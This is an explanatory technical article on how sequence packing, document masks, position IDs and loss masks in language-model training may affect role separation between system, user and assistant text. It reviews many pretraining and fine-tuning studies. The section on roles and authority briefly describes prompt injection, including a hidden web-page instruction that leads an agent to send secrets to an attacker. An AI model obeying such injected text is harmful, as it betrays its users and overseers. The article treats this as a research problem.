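# How sequence packing and document boundaries affect the way language models learn conversational roles

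## How conversations become packed training text

Sequence packing places several documents or conversations in one sequence for training a language model. Training uses sequences of one fixed length, but the documents and conversations in the training data vary from a few words to whole books, so engineers pack them together to avoid wasting computing time on unused space. Packing also determines which text comes before which during training, and whether the model can use that earlier text. It may therefore affect how well chat assistants learn to handle text according to its source. They need this skill because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's requests, their own earlier replies and the contents of web pages as one continuous run of text.

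### One sequence for a whole conversation

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or special markers that developers reserve for showing structure. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Chat software instead stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and a text. The common roles are system (the developer's standing instructions, usually at the start), user, and assistant. Agents that browse the web or run programs add a tool role for the results, and reasoning models add a role for the model's reasoning.

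A chat template is the fixed format that turns this list into one token sequence. It puts a role tag, made of special tokens that label the source, before each message and, in most formats, an end-of-turn token after it. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence. If the software leaves out the tokens that open an assistant message, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

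There is no standard set of tokens for marking roles. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One puts each user message between a pair of markers, while the other, Zephyr-7B, puts a user or assistant tag before each message. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study of what happens when the same text appears under different role tags, found that model families use entirely different token sequences for the same role.

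A boundary token marks where a whole document begins or ends. Google's Gemma models use both boundary tokens and turn tokens. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), every conversation must open with a beginning-of-text token, and a pair of turn tokens encloses each message, with the name of the role after the opening turn token.

### What the model trains on

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a huge corpus of web pages, books and code, and an optimiser adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Supervised fine-tuning then continues this process on example conversations formatted with the chat template.

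The stages differ in which tokens count. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a paper on a new model design, gives both objectives in full. For a sequence of $S$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_S$, the pretraining loss for one sequence is the average penalty over every next-token prediction:

$$L_{\text{pretraining}} = -\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{t=1}^{S-1}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Fine-tuning multiplies each term by a flag $m$, which is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for system, user, tool and padding tokens, and divides by the number of flags that equal 1:

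$$L_{\text{fine-tuning}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_{t=1}^{S-1} m_{t+1}}\sum_{t=1}^{S-1} m_{t+1}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

These flags form the loss mask, which sets which tokens the model trains to predict. A token marked zero is not a target, but it stays in the context. The user's words therefore still affect the prediction of the reply, and training still adjusts how the model processes them to the extent that this improves that prediction.

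The loss mask therefore determines which role the model learns. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, fine-tuned a model to simulate users by training it on the user turns in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then used the model as a conversation partner for training assistants.

Attention and position IDs also matter for packing. Attention lets the model use information from other tokens while processing one token. Causal attention restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it, so the model cannot use the tokens it is learning to predict. The first token, which all the others can attend to, often becomes an attention sink, meaning that it receives a large share of attention whatever its content. A position ID is the number the model uses to represent a token's position.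 Some models learn a separate vector for each position. Many current models instead use rotary positions, where attention between two tokens depends on the difference between their position IDs.

### Why engineers pack, and how

Processors handle training data most efficiently in blocks of equal size. The simplest way to make sequences equal in length is to pad the short ones with dummy tokens. Krell, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination*, measured the amount of padding in training data for BERT, an earlier model that attends in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words. At a sequence length of 512, BERT's Wikipedia data came to 8.33 billion tokens, of which 4.17 billion were padding. In one small dataset of short sentences, 89% of the tokens were padding.

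Packing replaces the padding with more text. The first step is to choose which items go together. The crude method packs items in the order they arrive, and Krell and colleagues found that it left roughly a fifth of each pack empty. Their own method treats the choice as a bin-packing problem and finds combinations of up to three lengths that fill a pack exactly. It raised the share of real tokens to 99.7%, and training ran about 1.9 times as fast as with padding.

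Engineers next join the items into sequences of a fixed length. For a causal model, they can concatenate all the documents and cut the result at regular intervals, because a cut at the end of a sequence cannot affect the tokens before it. OpenAI did this for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes full windows of 2,048 tokens, with several documents in a window when they are short.

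When a document is sliced, the piece after the cut loses its beginning, though the piece before it is unharmed. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, notes that a window of 8,192 tokens breaks *Moby-Dick* into 35 fragments. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a large open-weight model, describes a training run that used both slicing and whole documents. In pretraining, the developers joined documents with one end token after each and split the result into sequences of about 16,000 tokens, choosing new cut points for long documents on every pass through the data. In the next stage, they kept documents whole. They discarded any that exceeded the limit, put each of the others into the fullest pack that still had room for it, and filled the leftover space with padding. They say keeping documents whole is beneficial but give no figure for the gain.

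Packing also requires a choice of attention mask. In unmasked packing, ordinary causal attention runs across the whole pack, so a token can attend to earlier, unrelated items. GPT-3 was trained this way. Brown and colleagues argued that the end-of-text token between documents gave the model enough information to infer that the text before it was unrelated. A document mask instead lets each token attend only to earlier tokens in its own document or conversation. Krell and colleagues built a two-way version for BERT, and without it the training loss became drastically worse and did not recover with longer training. BERT is not a causal model, so the size of that effect is weak evidence about chat models, and the effects measured in causal models need separate treatment.

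By 2026 the document mask had become common. *FlashCP* (2026), a paper on spreading long sequences over many processors, describes packing with a document mask as widely adopted and names Meta's Llama 3 as a large model that used it. Unmasked packing was still in use, however. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which adds text about good conduct to pretraining, packed its ordinary web documents under standard causal attention, with position IDs that continued across the window.

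Position IDs can continue across items like this or restart at each one. In BERT, which has a learned vector for each position, accuracy without the restart stalled at 71.8%, just short of the 72.1% target. With rotary positions and a document mask, the choice should make no difference. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) explains that if a token can attend only within its own document, only distances within that document matter, and those are the same under either numbering.

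The last step is to set the loss mask, which is separate from the attention mask. The Beam developers excluded the first token of each new document, which the previous document could not help predict. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), a study of how to weight different sources of training data, dropped the first 100 targets after every end-of-text token. For conversations, developers usually train only on the assistant's text. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports doing this while packing many conversations into sequences of 131,072 tokens and keeping the boundaries between them.

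### Two conversations in one pack

For example, suppose two conversations are packed together. In the first, the system message is "Use English", the user asks "Peru's capital?" and the assistant answers "Lima". In the second, the system message is "Use French", the user writes "Say hello" and the assistant answers "Bonjour". If each word and each special token counts as one token, each conversation takes 12 tokens, and the two exactly fill a window of 24.

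| Token | Conversation | Position ID, running on | Position ID, restarting | Loss flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beginning of text | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| system tag | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Use | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| English | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| end of turn | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| user tag | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Peru's | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| capital? | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| end of turn | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| assistant tag | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
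| Lima | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| end of turn | 1 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| beginning of text | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| system tag | 2 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Use | 2 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| French | 2 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| end of turn | 2 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| user tag | 2 | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Say | 2 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| hello | 2 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| end of turn | 2 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| assistant tag | 2 | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| Bonjour | 2 | 22 | 10 | 1 |
| end of turn | 2 | 23 | 11 | 1 |

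Only four of the 24 tokens have a loss flag of 1: the two replies and the end-of-turn tokens that close them. The assistant tag has a 0 because the software supplies it when the model is used.

The grid below shows the attention pattern by message. Each row is the message a token belongs to, and each column is a message it might attend to. A filled circle marks attention that both kinds of packing allow, an open circle marks attention that only unmasked packing allows, and a dash marks later text, which causal attention always rules out. The beginning-of-text token counts as part of the system message. Within a message, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it.

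| | System 1 | User 1 | Assistant 1 | System 2 | User 2 | Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | ● | – | – | – | – | – |
| User 1 | ● | ● | – | – | – | – |
| Assistant 1 | ● | ● | ● | – | – | – |
| System 2 | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | – | – |
| User 2 | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | – |
| Assistant 2 | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● |

Ordinary causal attention allows 300 pairs of tokens in this window (24 × 25 / 2). The document mask removes the 144 pairs that join the two conversations (12 × 12) and leaves 156.

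The difference matters most when the model predicts "Bonjour" from the assistant tag just before it. With the document mask, that tag can attend to 10 tokens, including itself, and these contain one system message. Without the mask, it can attend to 22 tokens containing two system messages, one with an instruction to use English and the other French. Training rewards the French answer. To predict it reliably, the model has to give the second instruction precedence, which it could do by learning what the beginning-of-text token means or simply by favouring the latest system message.

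In both columns of position IDs, the assistant tag in the second conversation is six places after "French", as the argument about rotary positions requires. But if an engineer restarts the numbering and leaves out the mask, "Lima" has position 10 and the later word "Use" has position 2. The earlier word then appears to lie eight places ahead of the later one, which never happens in a single document under causal attention.

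Cutting a conversation between packs can separate a reply from the instruction it follows. If the window held only 16 tokens, the first pack would end at "French" and the next would start with the end-of-turn token that follows it. The model would then be trained to answer "Say hello" with "Bonjour" without seeing the instruction to use French.

### Roles, authority and the open question

Role separation is a model's ability to treat text according to its labelled role. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the system message asks for the verbs in a text and the user enters "Repeat: Access granted". A model that separates the roles picks out the verbs, while one that does not may obey the user's text and repeat the phrase.

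Role confusion means treating text from one source as if it came from another. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) applies the term to untrusted text that gains a role's authority by imitating that role.

The instruction hierarchy is the rule that system instructions outrank user instructions, which outrank text from tools and documents. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's version, a "Chain of Command" in which every instruction has an authority level and the model should follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict.

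Prompt injection is untrusted text that a model obeys as an instruction. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a web page contains a hidden instruction to send a file of secrets to an attacker, and an agent summarising the page may carry it out.

Role tags and boundary tokens are tokens like any other, and a model learns what they mean from the text around them in training. It should learn to disregard earlier text after a boundary token, but after a user tag, it should give the system message as much weight as before. Some chat formats use boundary-like tokens within a conversation. Zephyr's template ends every message with the end-of-sequence token, the kind of token that pretraining pipelines place between documents. The chat template for the Japanese model PLaMo 2 is built around a separator token that, according to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), already appeared throughout the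 model's pretraining data.

No one appears to have published a direct test of whether what a model learns about boundary tokens carries over to role tags. Such a test would train otherwise identical models with different packing or masking, then measure their role separation. In the closest work, Wang and colleagues changed the position IDs of the user's tokens during fine-tuning and found that role separation improved, but they did not vary the packing.

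## What models learn when earlier documents stay visible

With unmasked packing, the model can attend to earlier documents that are usually unrelated to the one it is predicting. It could learn to ignore them at each boundary, and several pretraining experiments give some evidence of how far it does. None of these experiments involves conversations, so they don't directly show how models learn roles, but chat models are built from pretrained models and may retain behavior learned in pretraining.

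### Two training objectives

Take a pack of $L$ tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_L$, and write $s(t)$ for the position where the document containing token $t$ begins. In unmasked packing, the probability the model gives to the pack is

$$P(\text{pack}) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

With a document mask, it is

$$P(\text{pack}) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(x_t \mid x_{s(t)}, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

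Training raises this probability in both cases. Only the context differs.

Suppose a randomly chosen recipe comes before a Python script. The recipe contains no information about the script, so a perfect predictor that recognised the boundary would give the same probabilities under either objective. A real model has to learn to discount the recipe, and with standard attention it can't do so completely. Attention converts the visible tokens' scores into positive weights that add up to one, so a low score can make a token's weight small, but only a mask makes it exactly zero.

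The model also needs a way to detect the boundary. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* relied on an end-of-text token for this, but not every pipeline puts one in the input. *Screening Is Enough* (2026), which compares a new architecture with the Transformer, packs documents with no marker between them. The target for each document's last token is an end-of-sequence token, so the model learns to predict where documents end. But without a mask between documents, it has to infer from the content alone that a new one has begun.

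### The cost of unrelated context

*Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two objectives by pretraining 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch. Every model trained on the same 150 billion tokens of web pages, books, code, encyclopaedia articles and scientific papers, in windows of either 2,048 or 8,192 tokens.

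Three of the four set-ups had no document mask. The first packed documents at random, and the second packed only documents from the same source together, so code never followed news. The third packed similar documents together, starting with a random document from a buffer of 3,072 and repeatedly adding the one most like the last until the pack was full. It measured similarity with BM25, a word-matching score common in search engines. The fourth set-up used the document mask.

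| Set-up | Perplexity, 2K | Perplexity, 8K | In-context learning, 2K | In-context learning, 8K | Factual recall, 2K | Factual recall, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no mask | 9.17 | 9.07 | 63.5% | 62.4% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Same source, no mask | 8.83 | 8.85 | 65.0% | 66.0% | 11.1% | 7.9% |
| Similar documents, no mask | 8.55 | 8.29 | 70.9% | 69.5% | 11.3% | 8.2% |
| Document mask | 8.41 | 8.08 | 70.5% | 71.2% | 11.6% | 11.0% |

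Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, and its score is the average accuracy on seven text-classification tasks. Factual recall is the share of trivia questions the model answered exactly, with no passage to consult.

The mask gave the lowest perplexity at both window lengths, and its lead over random packing grew from 0.76 to 0.99 in the longer window, where more unrelated text is visible. The difference was largest on code. In the longer window, perplexity on GitHub files was 7.50 with random packing and 5.01 with the mask.

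On six tasks that supply passages to answer from, the mask raised the average score from 30.3 to 32.5 with the short window. With the long window, it scored highest on five of the six. On the sixth, HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, packing similar documents scored 14.5 and the mask scored 12.6.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues gave the long-window models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. When the answer was near the beginning or middle, the masked model and the model trained on packs of similar documents both did better than the randomly packed model, even though training among irrelevant documents might seem like good practice for this task.

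The perplexity test scored each document with nothing before it. The masked model trained the same way, but the unmasked models usually trained with another document earlier in the context. Some of the gap may come from this mismatch rather than from a general weakness in the unmasked models. The gap would still matter in practice, because a prompt usually starts with an empty context.

The mask slowed training by about 4% when implemented with an attention program that handles document boundaries efficiently. Simpler implementations slowed it by 32% or 52%, which helps explain why developers had avoided masks.

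### Attention across a boundary

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the models ignored what came before an end-of-sequence token. They joined two unrelated documents with that token, cut the first to 256 tokens, and measured how much attention the second document still placed on the first. For layer $l$ and the token at position $p$ in the second document, their measure is

$$D(l,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{|C|} a^{l}_{p,i}$$

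Here $|C|$ is the length of the first document, and $a^{l}_{p,i}$ is the attention weight on its $i$-th token, averaged over the layer's attention heads. The weights for a given token add up to one, so $D$ is the share of attention that goes to the unrelated document. $D$ would be zero if the documents were perfectly separated.

The share, averaged over layers and 4,096 pairs of documents, fell as the second document went on, but in the unmasked models it was still 45–52% up to the 256th token. Packing similar documents together gave lower shares than the other two unmasked set-ups.

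If attention were spread evenly over all visible tokens, 80% would fall on the first document at the 64th token of the second, and 50% at the 256th, where the two documents are equally long. In further tests on Wikipedia and code, Zhao and colleagues found that the models did much better than an even spread, so they had learned to favour the current document. In the main test, however, the range at the 256th token includes the 50% expected from an even spread.

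The same test would have been hard to interpret for the masked model, because it had never continued a text after a visible end-of-sequence token. In its training, that token always came last in a document, and the mask stopped the next document from attending to it. Zhao and colleagues instead ran all four models with a newline between the documents. The masked model put the smallest share of attention on the first document, even though it had never had to ignore an unrelated one in training.

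Replacing the end-of-sequence token with a newline raised the unmasked models' perplexity by 13.5–15.3%, while the masked model's fell by 0.7%. The unmasked models had evidently learned to use the token, which partly supports the argument behind GPT-3's design.

The models' predictions got much worse, but their attention to the first document rose by only 3.4–4.6%, so the attention share is a poor guide to how much earlier text affects the output. A model can attend to a token but take little information from it, or take information that later layers discard. Attention sinks also make the share harder to interpret, because the first token of the whole sequence belongs to the unrelated document and any attention it receives counts towards $D$.

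*Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models of about 50 million parameters trained on hospital records, where each "document" is one patient's history of diagnoses, tests and treatments. Without a mask, tokens just after a boundary placed substantial attention on the previous patient's history. Yet adding the mask only slightly improved predictions of deaths and intensive-care admissions. Changing how often patients with long and short histories appeared in training helped more.

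These results suggest that a separator token does not by itself stop earlier text from influencing later text. The model has to learn to treat the separator as a boundary, and it may learn this incompletely. The size of the remaining influence is unknown. One way to measure it would be to change the first document, keep the separator, and see how much the predictions for the second document change.

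These results don't show that role tags are equally leaky. The models were small base models with no system messages, users or assistants, and role tags serve a different purpose from document separators, since the text before a role tag often should affect what follows. Fine-tuning experiments on packed conversations address the question more directly.

### Documents that lose their beginnings

Masking cannot restore text that slicing has cut off. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that defines a variable just before the cut and uses it just after. Training on the second piece teaches the model to use variables that its context doesn't define.

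The paper illustrates the problem with a small probability model. A coin toss sets the first token to 0 or 1. Each later token independently copies the first with probability $p$, which is above one half, and otherwise takes the opposite value. A language model trained on whole sequences learns to copy the first token. If the first token is removed from the training sequences, the model learns only that the remaining tokens tend to agree, because the token they copy is missing.

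When both models see the complete opening 0, 1, 1, with $p = 0.9$, the first correctly predicts that the next token will be 0 with probability 0.9. The second treats the initial 0 as another noisy copy, outnumbered by the two 1s, and gives 0 a probability of only $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. Ding and colleagues show that the second model always has a higher expected loss, even with unlimited training data, though the gap shrinks as the sequence gets longer. By analogy, a model that often trains on text with the opening missing might give too little weight to an instruction at the start, but no one has tested this for system messages.

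Their remedy is best-fit packing, which puts each piece in the fullest pack that still has room, as the Beam developers later did. It cuts only documents longer than the window and places the longest pieces first. For documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a window of 8, slicing at fixed intervals cuts three documents, while best-fit packing cuts only the 14-token one. On real data, the method needed fewer than three extra packs per 100,000 and processed a billion documents in about three hours on one processor thread.

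Ding and colleagues pretrained 13-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 7-billion-parameter models on code. Best-fit packing reduced the share of generated programs with undefined names from 9.5% to 4.0% on one coding benchmark. It also raised accuracy from 35.6% to 41.6% on a test where an instruction conflicts with a phrase the model has memorised. When asked for a three-sentence summary, the model trained on sliced documents wrote 4.9 sentences on average, and the best-fit model wrote 3.1. The last two are the closest of these pretraining results to following a system message, although neither test gave one speaker more authority than another.

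The best-fit models also had a document mask, which the models trained on sliced documents lacked. To separate the effect of the mask from that of best-fit packing, Ding and colleagues trained another 13-billion-parameter model on sliced documents with the mask and a 2,048-token window.

| Measure | Sliced, no mask | Sliced, mask | Best-fit, mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.64 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
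| Reading comprehension | 46.7% | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| Inference between sentences | 49.3% | 50.4% | 52.3% |
| Following the context | 40.6% | 42.4% | 46.3% |
| Summarization (word-pair overlap) | 12.16 | 11.79 | 13.14 |
| Common sense and general knowledge | 64.4% | 64.8% | 64.8% |

The mask accounts for all of the improvement in perplexity but only about a third of the improvement in following the context. Keeping documents whole accounts for the rest. That effect does not show up in perplexity, which is a reason not to judge packing methods by loss alone.

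Masking alone lowered the summarization score. Ding and colleagues do not explain the drop, and it could be chance because they did only one training run per set-up. Masking may have lowered the score because it leaves very little context for a piece that is missing its beginning, though the same would apply to the tasks that improved.

### When the earlier documents are related

A prompt with worked examples resembles a pack of related documents. It contains separate items that share a task, and the model has to carry the pattern from one to the next. Random packing doesn't reward looking back across a boundary, because the earlier documents don't help predict the later ones. An earlier document can help predict a similar one, so packing similar documents together gives the model practice at using earlier text. This may be why it raised in-context learning scores from 63.5% to 70.9% in the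 2,048-token models.

The masked model scored 70.5% without any such practice, so a model can gain this ability without related packs. A single document, such as a list of questions and answers, can also teach a model to continue a pattern. Zhao and colleagues considered whether related packs help because similar documents repeat the same rare words in clusters, which earlier research had linked to in-context learning. But the masked model did much better than the same-source model, even though their training sequences were equally clustered. They suggest that related packs help mainly because they distract the model less.

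*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) examines masking when data is limited and the model trains on the same text several times. For ordinary documents, masking again gave a better loss. When simple rephrasings of the documents were added, the effect of masking was too small to distinguish from noise. With related documents, such as news articles on the same events, letting the model attend to earlier documents helped substantially, but only when training repeated the data.

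The best attention setting therefore depends on which documents are packed together. Letting the model attend to earlier documents can be useful if they help predict later ones. But it would be a problem in a pack of conversations if the model learned to treat one user's instructions as evidence about what another user wants.

### Larger models and current practice

Masking appears to help less as models grow. In 2,048-token windows, it lowered perplexity by about 20% in a 0.3-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues trained on 13 billion tokens, and by 8% in their 1.3-billion-parameter model. It lowered perplexity by about 1% in Ding and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model. The studies used different data and the larger models also trained for longer, so size may not be the cause, but the trend would make sense if more capable models learn to ignore unrelated text on their own.

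It also fits what Meta reported about Llama 3. Freeburg notes that Meta found masks had "limited impact" in standard pretraining but were important for continued pretraining on very long sequences, though he gives no figures for either finding. DeepSeek-V3's developers packed documents without a mask. The 13-billion-parameter comparison appears to be the largest with published scores for next-token models.

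More recent tests show modest gains. *KORMo* (2025), a paper on a Korean–English model, reports tests of several masks on a smaller trial model. The average over nine benchmarks was 44.5% with the document mask and 43.4% without it, and the final model uses the mask. Replacing web text with synthetic text in the same trial raised the average by a similar amount, to 45.7%.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open family of models, describes using the document mask while extending the context length. It found that best-fit packing did substantially better than slicing on long-context benchmarks, but it gives no separate result for the mask. *From 128K to 4M* (2025) instead leaves attention open across documents and puts separators between them. Removing the separators lowered the score on RULER, a long-context benchmark, from 80.2 to 79.2 for inputs of up to a million tokens, and two other benchmarks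 showed similar drops. Separators thus help a model that can attend across documents, although here by only about one point.

Document masks may matter more when a model can use later text as well as earlier text. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion language models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters, which fill in hidden tokens using text on both sides. They report that the document mask consistently did better than two other training techniques, but publish no scores for the comparison. Later documents can also interfere with earlier ones in such models, so the result may not carry over to next-token models.

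By late 2026, at least one very large model had used the mask throughout pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes this 501-billion-parameter model, which also restarted position IDs at each document boundary. The report does not compare this setup with unmasked packing.

Developers can also apply a mask inside a document. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* packed ordinary web documents without a mask, but inserted short reflections, each marked by a token as the assistant's, into some safety-related documents. It blocked all later text from attending to the reflection and gave that text the position numbers it would have had without the insertion. The model therefore learned to write in the assistant's voice at that point, but its predictions for the rest of the document never depended on the reflection.

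## Packing whole conversations during fine-tuning

Several studies have compared ways of packing conversations for fine-tuning, but they score the models on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. None of them measures role separation, so any conclusion about roles drawn from their results is an inference.

### Packing compared with padding

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied role separation, made the broadest comparison in *Packing Analysis*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 base models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on four datasets of 69,000 to 1.2 million conversations. With padding, each training sequence held one conversation. Random packing joined all the conversations and cut the result every 4,096 tokens, even in the middle of a conversation. Greedy packing sorted the conversations by length and put whole ones together until no more would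 fit. The loss covered only the assistant's replies. The paper does not describe a document mask, and argues that the end-of-sequence token between conversations lets the model tell them apart.

The table gives the average over six benchmarks and the score on one of them, IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a minimum word count.

| Conversations | Model | Average, padding | Average, random | Average, greedy | IFEval, padding | IFEval, random | IFEval, greedy |
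|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69,000 | 8B | 49.6 | 49.5 | 50.6 | 56.0 | 51.6 | 57.1 |
| 326,000 | 8B | 46.7 | 47.7 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 46.4 |
| 652,000 | 8B | 49.0 | 49.0 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 50.3 | 52.7 |
| 1.2 million | 8B | 54.3 | 55.0 | 55.1 | 48.4 | 49.5 | 51.6 |
| 69,000 | 70B | 61.5 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 51.8 | 61.0 | 64.3 |
| 326,000 | 70B | 62.0 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.1 |
| 652,000 | 70B | 62.6 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 53.6 |
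| 1.2 million | 70B | 66.1 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 56.8 |

Greedy packing had the best average in seven of the eight rows and the best IFEval score in all eight. It also cut the longest run, the 70B model on 1.2 million conversations, from 51 hours to under 8. Wang and colleagues conclude that the advantage of packing grows with model size. Their averages support this on three of the datasets, but the smaller model gained more on the dataset of 652,000 conversations.

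Some of the gain from packing over padding may come from a difference in batch size. All three methods used the same number of sequences per weight update, but a packed sequence holds several conversations. The padded models therefore made about three to six times as many updates as the randomly packed ones, each based on fewer conversations.

Random and greedy packing used more similar numbers of updates, so comparing them gives better evidence about the effect of cutting conversations. Judging by the update counts, random packing cut roughly one conversation in every three to six. Greedy packing scored 0.9 to 5.8 points higher on IFEval, which Wang and colleagues attribute to keeping conversations whole. Because the test has only 500 prompts, chance could explain a gap of two or three points in any one row, but it is less likely to explain eight gaps in the same direction. The result also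 agrees with the pretraining experiments in which keeping documents whole improved a model's use of its context.

The study also found a case where packing did harm. Without masking, a pack of single-turn conversations looks like one long conversation in which the earlier turns never help with the later ones. Wang and colleagues call these "fake" multi-turn conversations and suggest that they teach a model to neglect its context. When they fine-tuned the 8B model on 200,000 single-turn conversations, packing caused a large drop on MATH, a test whose prompts begin with four worked examples. Adding a 2.5% to 5% share of real multi-turn conversations restored the score. However, another dataset of 200,000 single-turn conversations produced no such drop. Wang and colleagues suspect that data quality explains the difference, but they did not test this.

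If their explanation is right, the same habit could affect roles, because a model that had learned to disregard everything before the latest user tag would also disregard the system message at the start of a long chat. No one has tested this. The risk should be greatest when the format doesn't mark where a new conversation starts. In the notation of *Packing Analysis*, the same end-of-sequence token separates turns within a conversation and conversations within a pack. With such a format, a model could distinguish a follow-up question from a new user's first message only by the content.

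### With and without a document mask

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold Filtering Packing for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, directly tested the effect of a document mask. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets, five times for each setting. Adding the mask to random packing left three of the nine scores unchanged and raised the other six by at most 1.1 points. This effect is much milder than their warning that a model might produce "3 x 2 = Bonjour" if a multiplication exercise and a French exercise share a pack.

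The mask made more difference in a classification test used to study bias. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy was 84% with padding or masked packing and 78% with unmasked packing. With 4 or 32 examples, the unmasked model was two points ahead of the masked one, which is within the margin of error. As in the pretraining tests, the unmasked model may have scored lower without examples because its training rarely included a question with nothing before it.

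Dong and colleagues' own method lets tokens attend across examples in a pack and chooses which examples to pack together. It converts each instruction into a vector and moves from one instruction to the nearest unused one, skipping any that are too close to the last few, so each pack contains related but varied tasks. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, this raised Llama 2's score from 26.1 with random packing to 33.6, and Llama 3's from 62.1 to 66.7. Packing each example with its nearest neighbours did worse than random packing on eight of the nine scores, partly because examples that were close to many others kept recurring, including one Python exercise that appeared in 94 packs.

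The GSM8K prompts include four worked examples, so practice at using earlier items may explain part of the gain. But scores also rose on HumanEval, a programming test with no examples in the prompt.

Packing also changes how much each reply counts toward the loss, and Dong and colleagues tested a correction for this too. When the loss is averaged within each sequence, a 2-token reply and a 200-token reply count equally if each has its own padded sequence, but the longer one counts a hundred times as much if they share a pack. Giving every conversation equal weight again lowered five of the nine scores and raised two, so this side effect does not appear to have hurt the packed models' performance.

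*Mixture-of-Instructions* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found much larger effects from masking, in both directions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-7B-chat on dialogue, code, mathematics and tool use, with a different system message for each, such as "You are a helpful assistant" for dialogue and "You are a programmer" for code. Besides open attention and a document mask, they tried a chunk mask, which groups one example of each kind and allows attention within the group but not between groups.

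| Attention | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | GSM8K (maths) | MATH (maths) | T-Eval (tools) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 57.9 | 61.8 | 75.4 | 31.7 | 64.3 | 58.2 |
| Document mask | 60.3 | 54.8 | 69.4 | 29.5 | 69.5 | 56.7 |
| Chunk mask | 60.4 | 61.0 | 74.5 | 31.9 | 68.2 | 59.2 |

The document mask improved tool use by 5.2 points but lowered GSM8K scores by 6.0 and MBPP scores by 7.0. The chunk mask kept most of the benefits of both. Xu and colleagues suspect that interference between examples causes the pattern, but did not test this.

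The system messages offer another possible explanation. Xu and colleagues ran their benchmarks with the default system message, "You are a helpful assistant", which appeared only in the dialogue examples during training. With the document mask, the model was trained on mathematics and code only under other system messages. With the chunk mask, the dialogue example came first in each group, so the model could attend to the default message while learning to write code and may have come to associate the two. Xu and colleagues do report that their method carries skills over from the specialised messages to the default one.

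If that is what happened, part of the benefit came from one conversation's system message affecting another. This is useful for a general assistant, but role separation requires the model to apply each system message only to its own conversation. But the explanation is incomplete, because the document mask raised scores on HumanEval and tool use despite the same mismatch.

The same study includes a score for the second turn of a dialogue, the closest any of these experiments comes to testing conversation. Without a mask, ordinary packing raised the first-turn score on MT-Bench, a graded dialogue test, from 5.81 to 5.99 out of 10 but lowered the second-turn score from 4.60 to 4.20. Balancing the four kinds of data within each pack, still without a mask, raised the second-turn score to 5.01, so omitting the mask doesn't always harm later turns.

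*Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with and without packing on examples of step-by-step reasoning. Packing gave better results on four benchmarks, worse results on two and the same result on one. The biggest difference was on graduate-level science questions, where the model scored 46.5 with packing and 34.7 without it. The biggest loss from packing was on a 30-problem mathematics contest, where the score fell from 22.0 to 18.7, equivalent to one problem.

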